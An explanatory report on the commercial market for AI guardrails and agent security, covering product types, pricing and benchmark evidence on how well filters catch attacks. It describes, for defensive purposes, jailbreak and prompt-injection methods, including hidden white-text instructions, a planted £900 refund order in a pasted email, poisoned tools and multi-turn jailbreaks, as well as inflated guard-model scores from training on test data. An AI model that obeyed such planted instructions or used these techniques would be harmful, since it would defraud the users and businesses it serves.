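# The Market for Third-Party AI Security and Guardrails: Incentives, Consolidation and Liability

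## What do AI security vendors sell, and where do their products sit?

AI security vendors sell protection for AI systems they did not build. Some of their products filter the text going into and out of a language model. Others control which tools an AI system can use, monitor how it uses them, attack it to find weaknesses, or record its activity for later review. The customer is usually a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations, such as a bank whose chatbot answers questions about its mortgages. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and supplies it to many deployers. The vendor, deployer and developer can therefore all affect the safety of one chatbot, and each can see different parts of what happens inside it.

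An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email, databases or code. A shop's chatbot is an agent if it looks up an order and pays the refund, but not if it only explains the refund policy. A guardrail is software outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and can allow, change or block them. A simple guardrail removes card numbers from a reply before the customer reads it.

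A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused a phishing email might ask instead for a scene in a novel where a fraudster reads his email aloud. Prompt injection works through material that the model reads. A user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a prompt injection. Usage varies, though. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of test laboratories and security companies, also counts manipulative instructions typed by the user as prompt injection, and its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) call the hidden kind "indirect".

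### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent on a model it rents from a developer. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken, asks for a refund, and pastes in an email that seems to come from the courier. A fraudster wrote the email and hid an instruction in it for the agent to refund £900 to a card the customer has never used.

**User input.** The shop provides the first protection itself by requiring customers to log in and limiting how many messages each account can send. It also knows what the customer bought and its own refund rules. The other two parties know these things only if the shop tells them.

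**Input filter.** The next check usually comes from the cloud company hosting the model or from an AI security vendor. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between companies and the models they use, lists masking personal data and detecting prompt injection among the typical checks at this stage. The filter can check only the text the shop sends it. In this case the attack is in the pasted email, so the filter will miss it if the shop sends only the customer's own sentence.

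**The model.** The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, and it may ignore the planted instruction. The model works from everything the shop gives it, but neither it nor its developer can independently check the order. NeuralTrust, an outside vendor whose gateway can sit in front of models on Microsoft's Foundry service, inspects the user's input, the final answer, and the tool requests and results that appear in the response, but it does not see the model's internal reasoning.

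When an attack fails at this step, testers can easily credit the security product for the model's own refusal. Under AMTSO's June 2026 draft, testers should record such refusals separately and give the product no credit for them unless it demonstrably caused them. They should also confirm that each attack works with the product switched off. AMTSO's *Documents* page dates the adopted guidelines to 2 September 2026.

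**Tool call.** If the email tricks the model into calling the refund tool with £900 and the new card number as parameters, software can block the call before it runs. That software may come from the cloud host, a vendor or the shop's own programmers. Microsoft offers four checkpoints in Foundry: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checkpoints work only for agents and are still in preview. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, including one before and one after every model call and every tool call. At each point, a policy can allow, deny or escalate the action, or issue a warning.

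**Permission check.** This check determines whether this agent, acting for this customer, may pay out more than the price of the order, regardless of whether the text looks malicious. An identity vendor can supply the software that enforces such a rule, but only the shop can write it. The rule stops the theft even if the filter and the model have both failed, and AMTSO would give a product full credit for stopping it this late.

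**Output filter.** The agent's reply passes through a second filter, which can catch a leaked password or an abusive sentence. This filter normally comes from the same supplier as the first, and the supplier sees the reply and perhaps the conversation that led to it. Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, which makes the chat seem faster. TrueFoundry's gateway skips its output checks on these streamed replies because the checks need the complete text, so a shop using it has to turn off streaming to have its replies checked.

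**Log.** Finally, the shop's own systems, or a vendor's, store the messages, tool calls and approvals. If the £900 has gone, the shop can use the log to find out which step let it through.

A vendor can attach its product to this chain in several places, and the position determines what the product can inspect. AMTSO's draft covers gateways, controls inside the agent, browser and laptop components, operating-system controls and cloud services. A gateway covers only the traffic that the deployer routes through it. Software on an employee's laptop can catch a coding agent deleting files there, but it can't monitor an agent running in a data centre. A component inside the agent can inspect its activity most closely, but the company has to install it in every agent it runs.

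### How a filter decides

The cheapest filters are lists of rules that look for forbidden phrases, patterns that match card numbers, or characters invisible to a human reader. They run almost instantly and give the same answer every time, but paraphrasing defeats them. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a rule-based scanner at the small company Workloft. The scanner checks the description of every tool the company's agents can use for hidden instructions. It also stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved tool to detect later changes. It caught all 20 poisoned tools planted for the test and flagged none of 42 real ones. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. Workloft acknowledges that an attack in plain language with no web address and no obvious mention of a secret could still get past the scanner. A tool that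 was already poisoned at the first scan would be recorded as good.

A small trained classifier handles new wording better. Its maker shows it many labelled examples of attacks and ordinary messages, and it learns to give each new message a score. The deployer or vendor sets a threshold, and the filter blocks every message that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of harmful inputs that get through) but raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that get blocked).

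Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked messages are harmless. If 1,000 of a million messages are attacks, a filter that catches every attack but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 9,990 harmless messages. About ten out of every eleven messages it blocks will be harmless.

Classifiers can be very fast. In September 2026, the vendor Lasso Security announced one that takes under five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors. The Agent Security Index, an online directory of these products, lists that figure, which comes from Lasso's own benchmarks.

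The most flexible design uses a second large model as a judge. The judge reads the conversation and a written policy, then decides whether the message or action breaks the policy. It can assess things that pattern matching can't, such as whether a £900 refund makes sense for a broken kettle. But every judgement requires another model call, and the judge has to read the same hostile text as the model it protects, so an attacker can try to fool both at once.

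Checks also add delay. An agent that makes ten tool calls, with a check before and after each, needs twenty checks. If each check takes five milliseconds, they add a tenth of a second in total; if each takes one second, which is plausible for a large model, they add twenty seconds. Google Cloud's customer-service agents can have a supervisor agent, which the deployer can set either to hold back the reply until it has finished its assessment or to continue assessing while the main agent proceeds. The second setting shortens the customer's wait, but the warning may come after the reply.

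Suppliers combine the designs and run the least expensive first. Flowable, which makes software for automating business processes, checks simple constraints first, then runs the other guardrails in the order the deployer has set. It recommends a guardrail agent for cases that depend on context. A failed input check can block the model call, which saves the cost of that call.

### Products beyond the filter

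Unlike filters, which work on content, the next group of products works on an agent's tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting software to AI systems. An MCP gateway controls which tools an agent can reach, and a scanner looks for malicious instructions in the tools' descriptions. The startup AIR Security, which had $50 million in funding when it came out of stealth, sells continuous vetting of this kind that also covers add-ons and their permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Such products stop an agent from picking up a poisoned or unapproved tool, but they do much less to stop it from misusing an approved one, such as the shop's refund tool.

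A gateway is also one more piece of software to attack. The Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* list includes a warning about a flaw in Docker's gateway that could let a malicious label on a software package run code on the host machine. Docker fixed it in version 0.42.2.

Discovery and runtime monitoring start from a more basic problem, that companies often do not know what agents they have. According to the Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* (2026), most of these platforms find agents, watch what they do and block unsafe actions. Rein Security's product runs alongside each agent and analyses its prompts, its calls to other software and its database access. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how the product learns a baseline of normal behaviour for comparison. This kind of monitoring suits attacks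 whose steps look innocent individually and harmful only in sequence. It is weak when the harmful act resembles routine work. For example, a fraudulent £40 refund would hardly stand out among the refunds an agent pays all day.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It gives the deployer a list of weaknesses to fix before launch but doesn't block attacks itself. The list covers only the attacks that the testers tried on the version they tested. The Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) separates testing an agent from testing a model, and advises buyers to check that a tool can attack the real application, plant instructions in documents and web pages, and hold a conversation over several turns. In the kettle case, a test of the model alone would not cover the refund tool.

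Identity and permission products give each agent its own account with limited rights. Two examples from the Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* list are Aembit, which issues short-lived credentials to agents, and BeyondTrust, which can require a person to approve high-risk steps. Unlike filters, these products do not need to recognise an attack to limit the damage. But they do not prevent misuse of the rights an agent has, so an agent with permission to refund £40 can still send £40 to the wrong person.

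Audit logs come last in the chain. The tools in the Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* list record each step an agent takes, but an ordinary log doesn't prevent any of them. A few tools go further. Agentmetry, for example, has an option to block an action before it runs, and it links its records cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected.

### How many products there are

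The Agent Security Index listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026. Forty-two were open source, counting paid products with an open-source edition, and 28 had been acquired or had a parent organisation.

| Category | Tools | Open source, wholly or in part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters and other guardrails | 17 | 5 |
| Gateways and scanners for agent tools | 17 | 12 |
| Agent discovery and runtime monitoring | 23 | 3 |
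| Red-teaming | 16 | 10 |
| Agent identity and permissions | 16 | 2 |
| Audit logs | 13 | 10 |

The Agent Security Index takes its facts from vendors' own sites, the code-hosting site GitHub and other public sources that it links to, and leaves a field blank when it cannot confirm something. It has not tested any of the products, as its *Agentmetry* entry makes clear. It may earn money from featured listings, sponsorships and affiliate links, though its stated policy is that payment never changes rankings. A listing is therefore evidence only that a product exists and of what its maker claims for it. Some listed products receive little or no maintenance. The developers of LLM Guard archived it in July 2026, and the code of another filter, Vigil, last changed in January 2024.

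The 102 tools come from fewer than 102 AI security vendors. NVIDIA has at least four entries. Google, a model developer, is listed for a filter that works on any company's model, and the red-teaming tool Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI. The 28 include agentgateway, an open-source project that a foundation hosts and no company has bought.

The count is also a poor measure of growth. The Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) counted 83 tools on 24 October. Four weeks later the list was almost a quarter longer, and the runtime category had grown from 12 tools to 23. Part of that increase probably comes from the directory adding products that were already on the market. The October list had no cloud-provider service among the gateways, but the November list includes one from Google Cloud that had been on general release since June.

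## How do the vendors make money?

An AI security vendor may charge for each piece of text it inspects, for each employee or agent it covers, or for a year's use of a whole platform. Some vendors sell tests, and others give software away and charge for a fuller version. None of these charges depends on how many attacks the product stops, which is hard to know because an attack the filter missed may go unnoticed, and the model might have refused a caught attack even without the filter.

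### Charging for text

Amazon, Microsoft and Google charge for their filters by the amount of text. Amazon and Microsoft count units of up to 1,000 characters. Google counts tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, which average about four characters in English.

Under this model the supplier earns the same amount whether a message is harmless or an attack, and whether or not the filter blocks the attack. It earns more when the customer sends more text, for example by screening replies as well as questions. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to the cost of Microsoft's filter, lists a spam or abuse campaign among the reasons a customer's bill might rise next month.

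The buyer saves money by inspecting less. Turbo360 advises customers to shorten long inputs where the filter doesn't need all of the text, and to skip the prompt-injection check on prompts their own software generates. Both measures can let attacks through. If the kettle shop sends only the first 1,000 characters of the courier's email, the fraudster can put the instruction further down. And a prompt that the shop's software assembles may still contain a stranger's email, so programmers who treat it as their own text can miss an attack.

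Customers can stop paying at any time, so a supplier with an obviously bad filter should lose revenue quickly. But customers can't tell from the bill whether a filter is bad. Microsoft bills all its text checks on one meter, so customers need their own logs even to see which check caused the cost.

### The cost of screening ten million requests

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $0.15 per 1,000 text units for a content filter, according to the price list for its model service, *Amazon Bedrock*. A filter for topics the deployer has banned costs another $0.15, and one that uses a model to find personal data costs $0.10. Lists of forbidden words are free. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* offers two million free tokens a month and charges $0.10 for each further million. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* has a free tier of 5,000 text records a month, and Turbo360 gives the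 paid rate as $0.38 per 1,000 records.

Two outside vendors, Noma and Zenity, publish prices through Security Hub, AWS's service for managing security products. Noma charges $8 per million tokens for monitoring and blocking while an agent runs if the installation is hybrid, and $16 if Noma hosts the software. Zenity also charges $16 for monitoring and blocking, and sells a narrower guardrail for $2.

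Suppose a large retailer's chatbot handles ten million requests a month. Each request contains 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens, and gets a reply of 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens. Checking every request and reply once covers 30 million text units, or about 7.5 billion tokens.

| Guardrail | List price | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | $750 |
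| Amazon content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 units | $4,500 |
| Microsoft Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 records | $11,400 |
| Zenity Guardrails for AWS | $2 per million tokens | $15,000 |
| Noma runtime protection, hybrid | $8 per million tokens | $60,000 |
| Noma or Zenity runtime protection, at the higher rate | $16 per million tokens | $120,000 |

The model calls themselves cost between $1,750 and $175,000 at the rates in Anthropic's price list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

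| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1,750 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $13,125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $35,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $140,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $175,000 |

With Claude Fable 5.2, Google's filter adds about 0.5% to the bill and Microsoft's adds about 8%. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Amazon's filter costs more than twice as much as the model, and the $16 products cost almost 70 times as much. A retailer that chose a small model to save money will find it hard to justify the more expensive screening.

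Guardrail products do different things, so the 160-fold range in their prices doesn't measure quality. According to AWS Marketplace's *Zenity AI Security & Governance Platform for Security Hub Extended*, Zenity's runtime product also reconstructs the sequence of an agent's actions so that investigators can see what happened and why.

The charges also depend on message length. If customers write 200 characters and get 300 back, Amazon still bills two full units per request, so its charge falls only to $3,000, while Google's falls to about $125. An agent that makes ten tool calls per request, with 1,000 characters sent and 1,000 returned each time, would raise Amazon's charge from $4,500 to $34,500 and Google's from $750 to $5,750. The charge for the model itself would also rise, because it has to process the tool results.

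Some guard models, which are language models trained to judge text against a safety policy, are free to download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard. The deployer still has to pay for the computing. AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens to run the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. If each of the retailer's checks includes a 1,000-token policy and produces a 100-token verdict, the month costs $1,425, less than a third of the price of Amazon's own content filter. The retailer would have to write the policy and test the results itself.

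Filter prices have fallen considerably. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gave Microsoft's launch price as $0.75 per 1,000 text records, about twice the current rate. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in content filter prices, to today's $0.15, so Amazon had also been charging $0.75.

A cloud company can charge little for its filter because the filter helps it sell model calls and hosting. Google Cloud includes three billion screened tokens a month in subscriptions to its security platform, Security Command Center. A startup that sells only a filter doesn't have that other income. This is probably one reason so many vendors now sell agent monitoring, for which they can charge many times more per token.

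### Charging per employee or agent

Charging per employee suits products that monitor employees' use of chatbots. Island and LayerX sell browser security with controls on what employees can put into AI tools. Each has a list price of $8.50 per user per month on AWS, so a company with 5,000 employees would pay $510,000 a year. Checking fewer prompts would reduce the vendor's computing costs but not the buyer's bill, which stays the same however many prompts employees write.

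Noma and Zenity charge $130 a month for each "resource" they track. According to AWS Marketplace, Zenity counts every agent, thread or connected resource that its product discovers. It therefore earns more when it finds agents that nobody knew about, which is what a worried buyer wants. It also earns more if it defines "resource" broadly. A buyer who fears the bill may connect only some of its systems, and the product would then miss forgotten agents in the rest.

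Cloud security has the same problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that some large organisations object to usage-based prices because their costs rise as they see more of their own systems. The vendor Wallarm responded by charging for each cloud account, regardless of how many APIs it finds there.

Vendors charge widely different prices to protect one agent. On AWS Marketplace, *Aizome Platform* costs $550,000 a year for 100 agents, or $5,500 each. Noma and Zenity charge $130 a month, or $1,560 a year. Britive, which manages access rights, charges $96 a year for an agent's identity and $528 for a person's. Opti, another identity company, charges only for people and covers software identities at no extra cost. These products do different amounts of work, and a buyer comparing prices per agent would struggle to tell which is expensive.

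### Annual subscriptions

Many larger customers buy by the year. AWS Marketplace's *Salt Agentic Security Platform* lists three tiers, all with the same core features, for Salt Security, which monitors agents and the interfaces they use. The tiers cost $250,000 a year for up to 100 million requests a month, $580,000 for up to 500 million, and $1 million for up to two billion. A customer that uses its whole allowance pays about 21 cents per 1,000 requests in the lowest tier and 4 cents in the highest. Unlike a charge per request, an annual fee gives the customer no reason to inspect fewer requests until it approaches the limit.

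Lasso Security charges a subscription plus a usage fee. According to AWS Marketplace, the customer owes the full annual fee however little it uses, pays extra for usage above the agreed amount, and cannot get a refund. The vendor may therefore be paid before a serious attack tests its product, and then needs the customer to renew. By the time of renewal, the customer will have seen the dashboard, monthly reports and support staff many times, but perhaps none of the attacks that got through, so vendors have good reason to spend on what the customer sees.

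Published annual prices are only a rough guide to what customers pay. The AWS Marketplace listing *Protect AI The Platform for AI and ML Security* shows four products at $1 a year each, which must be a placeholder for a negotiated price. AWS contrasts its own published rates with the long negotiations, private deals and multi-year commitments it says are usual elsewhere.

Even the published rates can be hard to compare. Noma lists its runtime protection as pay-as-you-go, but the monthly minimum works out to $28,000, or $336,000 a year. Noma also sells an annual contract that combines discovery, testing and runtime protection, listed on AWS Marketplace at $200,000 per unit. Larger customers buy more units.

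### Paid tests and free software

Noma lists its red-teaming tests on AWS at $650 each, with a minimum order of 167 tests, or $108,550. Charging per test rewards quantity, because a hundred variations on a known trick earn a hundred times as much as one new attack that took a week to invent. Consultants who test by hand usually charge for their time, which leaves them freer to pursue a difficult idea but makes broad coverage expensive.

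A tester that also sells guardrails has a further interest in the result, because every weakness it finds gives the customer a reason to buy its guardrails. The weakness may be real, but the cheapest remedy could be to remove the agent's permission to pay refunds above £40, and a guardrail vendor earns nothing from that advice.

Free software also brings in customers. The open-source version of LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 2,000 model services, has over 40,000 stars on GitHub, while the enterprise version has no public price and customers have to ask for an offer, according to AWS Marketplace listings. An engineer can install the free version without asking for money. If the company comes to depend on it, the maker can sell the enterprise version to a customer who already knows the product.

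Under this model, vendors benefit from wide adoption and from withholding the features that large companies need. Users who never pay depend on the vendor's continued interest. When LLM Guard's developers archived it, for example, anyone still relying on it had to maintain it themselves or find a replacement.

### Who buys, and with whose money

Jonathan Care, a KuppingerCole analyst who earlier defined the fraud-prevention market for the research firm Gartner, thinks security for agents is at a stage similar to that market's early years. He told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that fraud then fell between the payments, risk and IT teams, none of which owned the budget, and that vendors sold each team part of an answer.

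A product's pricing suggests who might buy it. A filter priced per token can go on the cloud bill that an engineering team already manages. A browser product priced per employee fits more naturally with a security team's other licences. Aizome also markets to compliance staff, offering "board-ready" risk reports and help with data-protection and cybersecurity rules. Sales material shows whom a vendor hopes to reach, but someone else may sign the contract.

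Some of the money comes from budgets that companies have already committed to cloud providers. Large customers often promise to spend a certain amount with a provider in return for a discount, and purchases from Noma, Zenity and the other vendors in AWS's plan can count towards that amount. Suppose a company has committed $10 million for the year but expects to use only $9 million. It can buy up to $1 million of security products without increasing its total spending. Being on the cloud provider's list may therefore matter as much to a vendor as having a slightly better product than an unlisted rival.

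AWS gives an example of a monthly bill for a company that runs its software in the cloud. Noma's runtime protection accounts for $40,000 of the $118,170 total, or about a third. AWS lists this as the price of five million tokens, but at $8 per million, $40,000 would buy five billion.

Buying this way can also be quick. AWS says its largest security customers began with a click, without a formal tender or a six-month evaluation. That saves time, but buyers normally use a tender or a long evaluation to test whether the product works.

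The event that prompts a purchase affects what the buyer wants. After an incident such as the £900 refund, the shop wants to fix one particular vulnerability, and it can replay the attack to see whether a product stops it. After an audit, any reasonable product may satisfy an auditor who has written that the company does not screen for prompt injection. Care advises founders to show in numbers that they reduce losses, save analysts' hours or close an audit finding, but only the first has much to do with stopping attacks.

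Customers' questionnaires work in much the same way. If a bank asks its payroll supplier whether it monitors its AI agents, the supplier needs to be able to answer yes before the bank signs the contract. A new rule can put a whole industry in a similar position at once. In these cases, the company buying the security product pays largely for proof that a protection exists, so a mediocre product with good reports may serve it as well as an excellent one.

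### Investors' money and the size of the market

Startups can also spend money raised from investors. Rein Security, the agent-monitoring company, raised $25 million in October 2026 from Glilot Capital, Sienna Venture Capital and three other investors, bringing its total to $35 million, as Wheatley reported. Rein would have to sell 125 annual contracts at $200,000 each to match that round. AIR Security's $50 million in funding became public a month before Rein's round.

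These rounds came during a good period for security startups. The research firm Pinpoint counted 62 seed and Series A rounds, the earliest stages of venture funding, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they raised $1.16 billion, or almost $19 million each on average, according to Care in his interview with Zorz. The figures appear to cover all of cybersecurity. Total funding rose about 50% from the previous quarter, although the number of deals fell at every stage.

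Care says investors look for AI companies because they expect to profit when the company is sold or listed on the stock market. A startup with such backers has to grow fast or attract a buyer, and it may sell below cost to do either, so some of today's prices may not last.

Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on what they include. Island's $8.50 price covers protection against phishing and malware as well as controls on AI use, so an analyst could count all, some or none of the $510,000 that a company with 5,000 employees pays for it. Google's bundled tokens have no price of their own, so a count based on sales of filters would leave them out even though they protect real traffic. Including identity products could also enlarge the total, since the same vendors often cover people and agents under one contract.

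Listed companies face the same choice when they report revenue from AI security. A company that adds agent monitoring to a security package its customers already buy has to decide how much of the package's price to assign to the new product, so it can report fast growth in AI security even if its customers spend little more in total.

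## How well do outside guardrails work, alone and in layers?

The miss rate and the false positive rate measure a guardrail's two kinds of mistake. A deployer also needs to know the precision, the share of alarms that are real, because someone has to deal with each alarm. Precision depends on both the guardrail and how common attacks are, so the same product can have a precision of 99% in a test and 2% in deployment.

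### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a deployer receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. The filter would flag 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests a day, so under 2% of its alarms would be real. If an analyst needed two minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms would take about 170 hours, or more than twenty people working eight-hour shifts. If the filter instead blocked flagged requests automatically, about 5,000 harmless requests a day would be refused.

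The same filter looks much better when attacks are common:

| Attacks per million requests | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 4,900 | 79.5% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% |
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Whoever builds a test set chooses what share of it is attacks. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) used nine sets in which that share ranged from none to all, and was about 2% in ToxicChat. NeuralTrust reports a precision of 97.8% for its jailbreak detector on its own test, in which half the messages were attacks. The detector caught 91.2% of the attacks and had a false positive rate of 2.1%. At those rates, its precision would fall to about 0.4% if only 100 in a million requests were attacks.

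Accuracy, the share of all messages a filter gets right, can mislead even more, because a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.99% accurate on this deployer's traffic.

Retraining a filter, like moving its threshold, can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a free guard model that checks replies. In an early experiment, its developers relabelled 19,033 borderline replies in the training data as safe. This halved the false positive rate, but the share of harmful replies the model caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The developers then paired each safe reply with a similarly worded harmful reply to the same prompt, so that the model had to learn to tell them apart.

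### Tests of free guard models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models that anyone can download, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. The test used 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. It missed 18% of the harmful prompts and blocked 8.8% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B blocked only 2.7% of the harmless prompts, but it missed 78% of the harmful ones.

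Most of the prompts came from public collections, but 145 were new. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

Training on test data could produce a fall like this. A model trained on a test prompt and its correct label can reproduce the label without learning to recognise that kind of attack. Its test score rises, but its miss rate on unfamiliar attacks doesn't change. A buyer who compares published scores may then choose the product that was trained on more of the test data.

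Young could not prove that this had happened. The new prompts may have been harder, and their author may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to work. Chance is a poor explanation for the 57-point fall, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points.

The new prompts also include a larger share of harmful ones. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. A model that lets almost everything through will therefore score worse on the new prompts, even if it catches the same small share of harmful prompts in both groups. This seems to explain most of Llama Guard 3 8B's fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each group. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but three in ten of the harmful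 new ones, so the different mix of prompts can't account for its fall.

Some makers disclose an overlap between their training and test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports overlaps in four test sets, from at least 3.2% to at least 27.1%. On the set with the largest overlap, the guard model caught 99.9% of attacks, while three rivals caught between 74% and 91%. The model must also have caught nearly all the attacks in that set that weren't exact copies of its training data, so copies can't explain its whole lead. But attacks from one collection tend to be similar, so the remaining attacks may still have resembled ones it was trained on.

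A test can also shape a product whose maker never trains on the test's prompts. HaloGuard's developers collected an earlier version's errors, including those on six public benchmarks, sorted the genuine ones by type, and generated new training examples of each type. This is a sensible way to improve a filter, but later scores on the same six benchmarks will probably overstate how well it works. The developers also found faults in the benchmarks. Of 3,107 apparent errors, 19.4% were wrong labels in the test data and 18.1% were disagreements about what the policy should forbid, with some errors counted in two categories. A difference of a point or two between good filters may therefore be due to the labels.

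### How much a guardrail adds to the model

Unlike Young's study, *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails together with the models they protect. It covered nine guardrail methods in thirteen set-ups, because some methods can check either the prompt or the reply. It ran nine types of jailbreak against each set-up and measured how many attacks passed the guardrail and how many ended in a harmful answer. A separate model, GPT-4o, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. To measure false positives, the study used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

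Without a guardrail, the attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B succeeded 23.7% of the time, averaged over the nine types. The best guardrail, a reasoning model called GuardReasoner that checked the prompts, reduced this to 13.5%. One method, SmoothLLM, raised it to 30.3%.

One type of attack, spread over several turns of conversation, had a large effect on these averages. It succeeded 91% of the time against the unprotected model and 92% of the time with GuardReasoner in place. Across the other eight types, GuardReasoner cut the average success rate by about three-quarters, from 15.2% to 3.7%.

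A guardrail can block many attacks and still add little protection. When Llama Guard checked prompts, it blocked about 30% of the attacks, but the share that ended in a harmful answer fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%, because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. To address this problem, the test laboratories' guidelines give a product no credit for the model's own refusals.

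False positive rates reached 8.3% on the ordinary instructions and 22.1% on the prompts that only look harmful. No guardrail was best on every measure. GuardReasoner was slow and used a lot of memory when checking prompts. Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard ranked first overall even though it missed almost 60% of attacks. Delay and memory use were two of the five equally weighted measures, and Prompt Guard did very well on both. A deployer who cares mostly about stopping attacks would rank the products differently.

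### Tests from 2026

Newer tests of free models give similarly mixed results. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guard models on 13 public data sets. Their average miss rates ranged from 46% to 59%, and their false positive rates from 6% to 10%. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the three, missed 49% of the attacks.

Several of these data sets contain prompt injections, which a guard model trained mainly to spot harmful content may detect poorly. This could be why Qwen3Guard-8B missed 46% of attacks here but only 18% in Young's test. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some blocked large amounts of safe content while others missed much of the harmful content. It described PolyGuard-8B as one of the more balanced models.

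The table applies these rates to the deployer with a million requests and 100 attacks a day.

| Guard model | Test | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyGuard-8B | *TRACE* | 90 | 91,000 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Young | 82 | 88,000 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Faulkner and colleagues | 54 | 70,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Faulkner and colleagues | 51 | 60,000 |
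| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | Faulkner and colleagues | 41 | 100,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Young | 22 | 27,000 |

False positive rates may be higher in these tests than in ordinary traffic, since test builders often choose harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. On a different set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.6% for Prompt Guard. At a million harmless prompts a day, even 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms. A filter that rarely blocks anything will also have a low false positive rate, so the rate means little without the miss rate.

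Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that anyone can download rather than the commercial products that deployers pay for. Young left commercial services out because their terms restrict this kind of testing. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used free models as stand-ins for closed ones. *GuardrailAgent* does include one hosted service, OpenAI's moderation filter, which wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless prompts.

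Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails on several commercial platforms and found that they blocked many harmful prompts but varied widely in effectiveness. It also found that they often mistook harmless code review requests for attacks. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security, so it has an interest in the result. Other published figures come from the products' sellers. For example, *Gate AI* (2026), itself a vendor's paper, traces a rival's advertised false positive rate of 0.1–0.2% to the rival's internal benchmark.

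Commercial filters may well be better than the free models. A vendor can see attacks on many customers and retrain its filter on those attacks, which the maker of a free model usually can't. But there is too little independent testing to show which ones are better, or by how much.

### Adding a second filter

A deployer with a mediocre filter can add another, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so 1% get past both. If the second instead misses 60% of those attacks, 6% get past both. In both cases, each filter misses 10% when tested alone, so a buyer can't tell from separate test results which case applies.

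Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two filters that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. A correlation of zero gives 1%, and a correlation of about 0.56 gives 6%. With a correlation of 1, the second filter misses exactly the same attacks as the first and adds nothing. The formula holds only if both filters check the same text. In a real chain, one layer may change the text before the next layer reads it.

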